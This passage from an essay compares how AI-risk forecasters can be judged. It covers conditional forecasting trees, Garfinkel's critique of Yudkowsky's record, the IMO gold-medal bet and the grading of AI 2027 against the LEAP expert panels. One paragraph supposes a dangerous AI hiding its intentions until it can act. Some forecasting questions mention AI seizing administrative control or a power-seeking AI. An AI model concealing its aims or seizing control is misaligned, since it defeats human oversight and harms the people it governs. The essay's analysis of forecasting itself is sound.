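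Her best argument is about reputation, and the tournament partly tests it. She suggests that if AI progress keeps surprising someone, we should be slower to believe that person when they dismiss AI as hype. By this standard, the superforecasters lost some credibility on AI between 2022 and 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for forecasts of AI milestones, which they consider a proper use of track records. It is still disputed how much a loss of credibility on milestones should reduce trust in forecasts of extinction, and the near-zero correlations give no reason to reduce it much.

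Hickman thinks policymakers should care less about the exact distribution of extinction estimates than about the events that would come before a catastrophe. Asking forecasters about those events is more promising, because some of their forecasts could be scored soon.

### Conditional trees

The 2022 questions were poorly suited to that purpose because the participants who were most and least worried about AI agreed on most of the shorter-range indicators. When two people give an event the same probability, its outcome is not evidence for either of them over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate and asked them to search for the questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds most. The concerned group gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12%.

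*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic way to find such questions. The researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that probability substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Interviewees could also name later events that would matter if an earlier one happened, so the questions branched like a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen.

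The team ranked the questions by value of information, a measure of how far a forecaster expects the answer to move her estimate. A large shift adds little to this measure if the event is very unlikely. If her estimate starts at 0.38%, a one-in-10,000 event that would raise it to 30% contributes only 0.003 percentage points to her expected movement. An event with a 5% chance that would raise it to 3% contributes 0.13 points.

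One of the 75 questions asks whether, by 2030, AI systems will have taken certain kinds of administrative control over people in some country. It would resolve "yes" if, for instance, AI systems kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Here is how that branch might look for two forecasters. The 17% is the average among the experts in the study and the 0.38% is the superforecasters' median from the 2022 tournament, but the other figures are invented:

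| | Concerned expert | Sceptical superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event by 2030 | 25% | 5% |
| Extinction through AI by 2100, current estimate | 17% | 0.38% |
| Estimate if the event happens | 35% | 3% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 11% | 0.24% |

The rows must be consistent, with each forecaster's overall probability equal to the weighted average of their two conditional probabilities. For the expert, 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 11% = 17%, and for the superforecaster, 0.05 × 3% + 0.95 × 0.24% = 0.38%.

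Suppose a deliberator trusts the expert and the superforecaster equally, so her estimate starts at 8.7%. If the event happens, both forecasters raise their estimates, and the average becomes 19%. The expert also gave the event five times the superforecaster's probability, so the odds that the expert is the better guide move from even to 5 to 1. With those weights, the deliberator's estimate is about 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the odds move to 1.27 to 1 in favour of the superforecaster, and her estimate falls to 5.0%.

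The most useful questions have both effects, but a question can have only one. If both forecasters gave the event a 25% chance, its outcome would still change their estimates of the risk, but the deliberator would learn nothing about whom to trust. If they disagreed about how likely the event was but thought it irrelevant to extinction, she would learn who was better at forecasting such events but little about the risk.

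McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. They expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum possible value of information. The five highest in each set were:

| Questions from the interviews | Score | Popular platform questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
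| Administrative control by AI | 3.55% | A long-running bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Emulation of a human brain | 0.23% |
| Developers must disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Human and machine intelligence reach parity | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the others (p = 0.025). Only eight people supplied these ratings, and they were answering hard questions, sometimes very quickly. Even the most informative question scored just 6% of the maximum, so any one event is unlikely to settle the argument.

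The two camps also wanted different evidence. Superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm caused by AI, while the experts cared more about advanced abilities and whether AI systems shared human aims. They may disagree about warning signs. If a dangerous system would hide its intentions until it could act on them, it would be a mistake to wait for visible harm, and a decade without any would do little to reassure the experts. McCaslin and colleagues caution that all their experts were highly concerned and all their superforecasters relatively sceptical, so they can't tell from the study whether the difference comes from training, forecasting skill or level of concern.

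Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to part of the tree. In the worked example, events up to 2030 will test the 25% and the 5%, but not the 35% or the 3%, which are probabilities of extinction and as unvalidated as the original ones. A tree at least separates the judgements a deliberator can check against outcomes from those they have to take on trust.

She can also take the expert's breakdown of the problem and fill in her own probabilities, as *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests. An official who understands elections better than she understands AI could supply her own figure for the chance that AI systems exclude voters, keep the expert's figure for what would follow, and see how much the total changes. She would then be deferring to the expert on only part of the forecast, which is easier to defend to the public than adopting the expert's 17% whole.

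In August 2024 the institute put four of the most informative questions on Metaculus, under the title *Conditional Trees*, along with the question about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030, as the answers come in, whether forecasters change their estimates by as much as they said they would.

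## The dispute over Yudkowsky's past predictions

Everyone in the 2022 tournament answered the same questions, but many of the people who shaped opinion on AI risk made their predictions in essays and arguments with one another. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread the idea that AI could destroy humanity, and by 2022 he was writing that it almost certainly would. Readers deciding whether to adopt his probability could judge him by more than twenty years of scattered writing.

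In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, advised readers to be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments and thought the danger from AI deserved serious attention. But he thought Yudkowsky's probability should get no more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who has spent a long time thinking about AI risk. Garfinkel's own estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

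Because the figures are so far apart, the weight given to each matters a great deal. Someone who starts at 5% and takes Yudkowsky's figure to be 95% moves to 14% if she gives his figure a tenth of the weight, and to 50% if she gives it half. Garfinkel feared that people who adopted very high estimates without good reason would neglect other dangers, suffer needless anxiety and make the subject look irrational to outsiders.

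### Three predictions

In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. He considered its deliberate misuse a virtual certainty and expected human extinction unless somebody built a superintelligent AI first. According to Garfinkel, this expectation was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first set out to build such an AI. The technology still has not arrived, so Yudkowsky expected it too soon, but nobody can tell whether he misjudged how dangerous it would be.

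In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the same passage he called this a guess that depended heavily on funding. The team never built the AI. His Brier score, where higher is worse, is 0.81 if he gave the range a 90% chance but only 0.25 if he gave it 50%. His institute also worked on Flare, a programming language that, according to its documentation, would solve problems that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel admits that he had not properly read some of the technical papers from this period that he thinks have held up badly.

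The third example is a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In Yudkowsky's typical scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement," a small team has a few deep insights and writes an AI that can reprogram itself, which then improves explosively. The team would need little computing power. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and what he called content, roughly what researchers now call data. AI developers have since relied on huge amounts of both, so Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side fits the past decade better.

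Yudkowsky gave no probability for the basement scenario. Its most dramatic part, the sudden jump, has not had a fair test because nobody has yet built the kind of AI he described. Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky, when pressed, found it at least plausible that economic output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But in the quotation in Garfinkel's footnote, Yudkowsky is more cautious, saying that such a rate didn't sound right except at the tail end, after the AI had nanotechnology, and that some years of slower progress would come first.

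Garfinkel's other examples are mostly arguments that he finds weaker than Yudkowsky did, with no outcomes to check. He later said he might remove one of them. In the discussion below the post, one reader cited Yudkowsky's insistence that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is plainly correct as another sign of overconfidence. A physicist replied that Yudkowsky's writing on physics had made him respect Yudkowsky more, because it matched his own conclusions. When there is no outcome, people can only check a claim against their own opinions, so these two readers drew opposite conclusions about Yudkowsky's record from the same claim.

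### What a list of errors can show

Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says that a fuller list would make a better impression. A list chosen this way can be weak evidence of a poor record. Suppose two forecasters have each made 40 bold predictions, and one has a 10% chance of getting each prediction badly wrong while the other has a 30% chance. A critic who searches all 40 for three bad misses will find them 78% of the time with the better forecaster and almost always with the worse one. Finding three multiplies the odds that the critic is reading the worse forecaster by only 1.3. If the critic had picked three predictions at random and all of them were bad misses, the factor would be 27.

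Garfinkel thinks selectively listing someone's errors is usually bad practice, but fair when that person is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of unfairness, because readers had already heard about the successes, but it doesn't make the list more informative. Garfinkel later explained that he had first meant to list the beliefs that guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. A complete list of those beliefs would have been much stronger evidence, but he dropped the claim that his examples were the right ones because he wasn't sure he could show it. A critic also pointed out that the two clearest failures came from the same early stage of Yudkowsky's career.

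Yudkowsky's defenders compared the nanotechnology essay to the foolish things that anyone might write in high school. Garfinkel replied that twenty isn't that young, and that few people of that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, then start an organisation to prevent it. He also found the old prediction strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one about AI. One defender replied that a young person who acts on an unusual belief deserves more credit than one who states it just as confidently and does nothing.

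Old predictions should count for less, since people's judgement usually improves. But forecasts about long-run technology can take decades to resolve, so excluding all old predictions would leave mostly those that nobody can score yet. Whether the forecaster has learned from a mistaken prediction matters more than how old it is. Yudkowsky has disowned what he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel says that Yudkowsky's writing about that period mainly explains why he took so long to see the danger of AI, rather than why he had expected nanotechnology and AI to arrive so early.

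### The price of original work

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest reply in the discussion below Garfinkel's post. He agreed that people relied on Yudkowsky too much and that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he argued that pioneering work is very different from forecasting the weather or next year's events, and that anyone who does it will have a mixed record. In his view, other thinkers have cleaner records largely because they made no big claims, often because they lacked the early insights. The effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which Ngo considered far better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

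Garfinkel answered that an unusually innovative thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve unusual weight. The first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some are early because they reach conclusions before the evidence supports them. People who accepted an idea after first dismissing it have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal.

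He also argued that Yudkowsky's influence on the world isn't a reason to defer to him. If Yudkowsky had never published, and a freak magnetic storm had given his readers the same ideas, his beliefs would have been just as accurate. One reader objected that someone whose work turns out to matter has shown good judgement about what is important. That seems right, but it is a better reason to take Yudkowsky's advice on what to study than to adopt his 95% estimate.

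Ngo proposed instead correcting Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence and then giving them substantial weight. His example was an organisation whose value depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Yudkowsky might put the probability that they are right at 90%, and Ngo might put it at 10%. If a funder halves Yudkowsky's estimate, then gives it 30% of the weight and Ngo's 70%, the result is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%. This is only about twice Ngo's estimate, and in a field this uncertain, a twofold difference seldom changes whether a funder makes a grant.

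Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied that other decisions depend far more on the number. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but in more than half of futures if the chance is below 50%. Ngo answered that a funder should give each adviser's whole outlook a share of her resources, rather than adopt Yudkowsky's numbers one question at a time. Shah thought this reasonable but said the shares would still matter, since cutting an adviser's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget.

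Splitting a budget prevents one extreme probability from deciding everything, but a legislator who must vote for or against a law can't split her vote and needs a probability or something like it. Ngo's correction also requires knowing how overconfident Yudkowsky is, and we can't estimate that from three errors selected by a critic or a list of successes selected by an admirer.

Ngo's point about people who make no big claims is also an objection to judging one thinker alone. Garfinkel made no claim about his own record, and he mentions only in a footnote that Hanson had praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end. Ngo added that some people state what they personally conclude, while others state a view they have already adjusted towards everyone else's. The second group will usually look better calibrated. Deliberators who defer to that group are deferring to people who themselves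 defer to others, much as the guru's followers do in Goldman's example.

Garfinkel took seriously the suggestion that a similar list could be compiled for any public intellectual, but he doubted that many would include anything like the nanotechnology prediction. However, he had not compared Yudkowsky with anyone on a common set of questions. He later conceded that his post hardly explored how to weigh these errors against Yudkowsky's long experience, and that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or dropped it.

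### A gold medal at the Olympiad

On one subject, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress than Yudkowsky, did state probabilities for the same event in advance. Christiano recorded them in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The two had looked for disagreements that would resolve soon and found hardly any. They settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and work under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI systems.

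Yudkowsky said "at least 16%" and that he would need to think more before naming a higher figure. Christiano said 8%, after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. When Yudkowsky didn't revise his figure, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky offered no number. Yudkowsky's wording referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, because he thought the Grand Challenge's open-source requirement could rule out a capable system. Christiano later wrote on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he hoped the bet would depend on an AI built before the contest, which was the more precise condition.

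In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result. The scores follow directly:

| | Probability of gold | Brier score with the gold | Brier score had there been none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 |

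Both scores are poor, but Yudkowsky's is better. He gave a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. Without a gold medal, it would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano had worked this out beforehand and said a win for Yudkowsky would earn him one "bit" of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky a two-in-three chance of being the better forecaster of such events. Yudkowsky would need five wins like this in a row for the odds to pass 20 to 1.

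Other people did better than both Yudkowsky and Christiano. A reader of Christiano's post gave 30%, on what he called just an intuition, which beat Yudkowsky by 1.9 to 1 and Christiano by 3.75 to 1. Another reader reported betting the market down from 58% to 40%, and even 40% beats Yudkowsky's figure by 2.5 to 1. If Yudkowsky deserves credit for beating Christiano, then by the same rule the first reader's unexplained hunch deserves nearly as much credit for beating Yudkowsky.

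Even a 2 to 1 update in Yudkowsky's favor may be too large. Christiano first wrote that a Yudkowsky win should justify an update of that size, then moved this to a footnote after a reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question. He agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little. If there was only a one in five chance that their forecasts reflected a real difference in how they understand AI, and both outlooks otherwise implied 12%, then Yudkowsky's outlook would on average have given the gold medal a 12.8% chance and Christiano's 11.2%. The ratio would then fall to 1.14 to 1.

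### From mathematics to extinction

Applying the Olympiad result directly to extinction would change the forecast far too much. Suppose a deliberator gives equal weight to one forecaster who puts extinction at 95% and another who puts it at 10%, for an average of 52.5%. If the first wins a bet on the Olympiad at 2 to 1 and she changes the weights to 2 to 1, the average rises to about 67%. This would make sense only if whoever better predicts the contest is, to the same degree, more likely to be right about extinction. There is as little reason to assume that for extinction as there is for questions about AI benchmarks.

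Christiano said in advance that the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete. He did expect a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI abilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. Anyone could make those changes without deferring more to Yudkowsky, and they matter more to a forecast of extinction than the single bit of credit does.

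The medal may have been weaker evidence about AI than it appeared. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), published in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. But this comparison is with the systems of mid-2025. The medal was still a surprise relative to what Christiano expected in 2021, so the ratio of 2 to 1 is unchanged.

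### What a fair audit needs

The Olympiad forecasts are easy to score because both men answered the same question with a number. An audit of a public thinker's whole career would have to extract comparable forecasts from old essays. The auditor would need all the dated predictions from a chosen period, or a random sample of them. Admirers and critics could both propose entries, but neither group should decide which ones count.

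Stated confidence is harder to recover. Participants in the discussion of Garfinkel's post couldn't agree even on Yudkowsky's current probability of catastrophe. Shah had heard 99.99% second-hand, while Ngo guessed about 95% and thought the higher figure might apply only if no "miracles" occur. If humanity survives, a forecast of 99.99% would incur a logarithmic penalty of 9.2 points, and 95% a penalty of 3.0. Where a thinker wrote only "probably" or "my guess", an auditor could convert the words to a range of probabilities and report the score at both ends.

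An auditor should score Yudkowsky's rivals the same way, preferably on the same events. If his record from the age of 20 counts, so should Hanson's and Garfinkel's from the same age. People who made no predictions should get no score, rather than a perfect one. Before looking at the results, the auditor should also decide how much to discount old predictions, how to treat several that depend on one event, and how much success on technical milestones should count towards forecasts of catastrophe. Otherwise an admirer can excuse the nanotechnology forecast because Yudkowsky was young, without accepting luck as an explanation for the Olympiad one, and a critic can do the reverse.

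Several recent audits meet some of these conditions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and publicly grades them the next. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The list is complete and dated, but the forecasters grade themselves, and a 48% hit rate could be excellent or poor depending on how unlikely the predicted events were.

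A 2026 audit by davegoldblatt extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts by Gary Marcus, an AI sceptic, and had Claude and ChatGPT score them. Of the claims that could be checked, more were right than wrong, and Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms. Collecting every claim avoids Garfinkel's selection problem. But many of Marcus's claims are related, and if the correlation between them were only 0.01, all 2,218 would provide about as much information as 96 independent claims. A high share of correct claims could also come from repeating safe ones.

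Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* covers both optimists and sceptics. Most of the predictions about 2025 that she graded overestimated progress. She calls her collection a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect the most progress. The commentators also answered different questions, mostly without giving probabilities. One did give a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (a famous open problem in mathematics) in 2025. None did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.36.

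*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Its strength is that it fixes the rules in advance by stating what evidence would change each verdict. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) goes further by giving numbers before the outcomes. For each of five fields, such as video and mathematics, it names one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the expected number of successes is five out of ten. If a rival forecaster put probabilities on the same ten tasks, the likelihood ratio between the two forecasters would be easy to calculate in January.

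## AI 2027 and the expert panels: two records on the pace of AI

By late 2026, anyone who wants to know how fast AI will advance can consult two sources that publish numerical forecasts with dates. The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters who write detailed scenarios under their own names. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a Forecasting Research Institute survey of several hundred people. On most measures scored so far, AI has advanced more slowly than the AI Futures Project predicted and faster than LEAP respondents predicted.

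### A story as a forecast

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote an imaginary history of 2022, then one of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the result "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, later worked with Kokotajlo, so he isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo has also graded the essay himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

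Kokotajlo fully expected events to diverge from his story. He asked anyone who held this against him to show a scenario they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. This guards fairly against hindsight, but he could win the comparison by default if few people wrote such scenarios.

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the essay. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 the project published its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which a fictional company automates its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. A story this detailed almost never comes true in full. If it had 20 steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of all 20 happening would be about 1%. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026),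 that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses is useful even when each is improbable.

### How the authors measure the pace

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast the world is moving along the scenario's path, rather than whether the scenario came true. It gives each measurable prediction a multiplier, which is 1 if progress matches the scenario and 0.5 if it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. Two months of predicted growth took about six, so the pace was roughly a third of the scenario's (own arithmetic).

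OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion AI 2027 predicted. AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

The authors made 15 such predictions, seven of them about computing power. The mean pace across predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. They preferred to average within categories first, so that computing power would count only once, which gave 58% to 66%. Their headline figure was 65%. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data pointed to "more like 75%", and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which they wrote with Brendan Halstead, gave a range of 70–90%.

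The authors turn the pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline. In AI 2027, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes place during 2027, so it begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff begins in December 2027 and ends in mid-2029. It would begin in May 2027 at 84% and in April 2028 at 58%. The choice of average therefore moves the date by almost a year, even if the pace stays constant. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and moved their own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

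### Grading one's own predictions

The authors publish their calculations, and in February they chose the least flattering averaging method, but they still had to make several decisions after seeing the results.

The August regrade dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions because they were old. This is sensible for estimating the current pace but not for judging the forecasters, because it removes the SWE-bench prediction, one of their worst. The largest error in August was on a survey of how prominent AI is in the public's mind. One author suggested in the discussion that they should perhaps have left the category out, since public awareness doesn't make AI systems more capable. The argument is reasonable, but they would have had less reason to look for it if the prediction had been right.

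A mistake in a published graph caused another difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a system's success rate falls below a given level. In February, METR's measurements for 80% success were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory in the faulty graph. The first figure is better for judging the model, and the second for judging what someone using the graph in 2025 would have learned from it.

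Uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of improving AI, was the hardest category to grade. Nobody had measured it directly, so the authors compared one estimate with another. In the discussion at Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, one author explained that the February grade of 17% was so low mostly because they had revised their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. In another reply, the AI Futures Project (2026) called the grade arguably too harsh. The original estimate came before a METR experiment in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools.

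The qualitative predictions leave even more room for judgement. The authors graded most of them as on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. They admitted that some described things already true in April 2025, which earn a forecaster no credit. AI 2027 also predicted that companies would update their models "frequently". The authors counted the faster release of new models as a success, but one reader had expected retraining every day or week and gave the prediction a B or B minus. Some errors were clear. AI 2027 put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors later put the lead at zero to two months. AI 2027 also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and the authors saw no sign that this had happened.

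A better test would be to ask outsiders in advance how likely they think each claim is. If a claim comes true, the likelihood ratio in favor of a forecaster who was certain of it is only 1.05 to 1 if the outsiders gave it 95%, but up to 10 to 1 if they gave it 10%.

### The panel

LEAP removes some of these difficulties because the people who choose and grade the questions aren't the ones who answer them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the public, planned to run for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, reports answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The same questions went to 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Fewer than half of the experts worked in computer science or industry, so a median over all the experts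 reflects the views of many people who don't build AI systems.

The panel's clearest published miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best system would score 14% on the hard problems in 2026, but a system reached 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Participants in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated progress on mathematics and reading tests.

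Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds this pattern more widely. He reports that over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says, what company heads promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months. He says his own 2025 forecasts also underestimated progress.

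However, the direction of the error can depend on the question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, an analysis by the AI Futures Project and two other groups, covers a survey of predictions about 2025. Respondents overestimated the year-end score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% when the result was 81%, but they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

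Organisers can also misreport their panels' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented the answers to one question as the probabilities of different scenarios for AI progress, but the question had asked what share of panellists would later choose each scenario. Someone who is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid progress" would answer 25%, even if she considers rapid progress impossible. The institute corrected the report after readers found the error.

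### Speeds, scores and probabilities

The AI Futures Project's 65% is a ratio of speeds, and LEAP's 14% is a predicted test result. Neither is a probability, so neither can go into the Brier formula. We can compare LEAP's error with AI 2027's if we convert test results into odds of solving a problem. In those odds, LEAP's median was too low by a factor of 3.0, and AI 2027's SWE-bench prediction was too high by a factor of 1.9. But the tests were different, and AI 2027 was predicting only a few months ahead.

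A ratio of speeds can also make a large error look small. Suppose a forecaster expects the length of task an AI system can do to double ten times in some period, and it doubles seven and a half times. The pace is 75% of the forecast, but the forecast length is nearly six times the actual one. In February the authors said that progress at the scenario's speed implied tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80% success by the end of 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives four hours for the strongest system METR had measured in early 2026. His later estimate, from a general index of AI ability, is about nine hours, almost four doublings short of 120.

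Scoring either source properly would require the probabilities its forecasters gave to a range of results. Two panellists could both have given a median forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, while one gave a 25% chance to a score of 33% or more and the other gave it 2%. The actual score fell in that range, which would favour the first panellist by 12.5 to 1, even though their medians were equally wrong.

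AI 2027 also deserves a milder verdict than "35% too slow" suggests. Its most likely single year for the events it described was 2027, but its median dates were later, and Alexander called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario". If AI 2027 gave an 80% chance to slower progress than in its story, and a sceptic gave it 97%, seeing slower progress favours the sceptic by only 1.2 to 1.

How the authors average their results can even change which forecaster the evidence favours. Take two invented forecasters who state probabilities for the pace relative to AI 2027. The fast one has a median of 100% and the slow one a median of 40%. Each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and gives about a two-thirds chance to being right within a factor of 1.5. The likelihood ratios for the published figures are:

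| Measured pace | How the authors got it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average over categories, February | 1.6 to 1 for the slow forecaster |
| 65% | Headline figure, February | 1.2 to 1 for the fast forecaster |
| 75% | Mean over single predictions, February | 2.6 to 1 for the fast forecaster |
| 84% | Median over single predictions, February | 4.9 to 1 for the fast forecaster |

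Scoring the 15 predictions separately wouldn't produce much stronger evidence, because with a correlation of 0.3 they are equivalent to only about three independent predictions. LEAP's benchmark questions are also correlated, so its underestimates are a reason to expect somewhat faster progress than its median forecast, but they shouldn't be counted as many separate failures.

### What each source expects

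The long-range forecasts seem incompatible partly because the sources are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project uses three milestones. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

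The LEAP figures below come from the institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The others come from the AI Futures Project's updates, including *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Source and date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Median 2029 | Not clearly stated |
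| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder | Median early 2030s | Not clearly stated |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Not clearly stated |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | As fast as technically feasible |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
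| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

Someone could expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction, because writing software is only one occupation. The two closest definitions are LEAP's AGI and the AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI. Top-expert-dominating AI requires more skill, yet the AI Futures Project expects it decades earlier, so the definitions can't explain the gap.

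The LEAP and AI Futures Project forecasts are both conditional, which makes their dates earlier. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Since the median date of 2050 assumes that they will, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that governments and companies don't deliberately slow development. If a decision-maker accepts a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, her overall probability should be 42%. The conditional figure is often more useful to her, since she may be deciding whether to impose a slowdown, but it isn't directly comparable with a forecast of what will happen.

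### The reversal of November 2026

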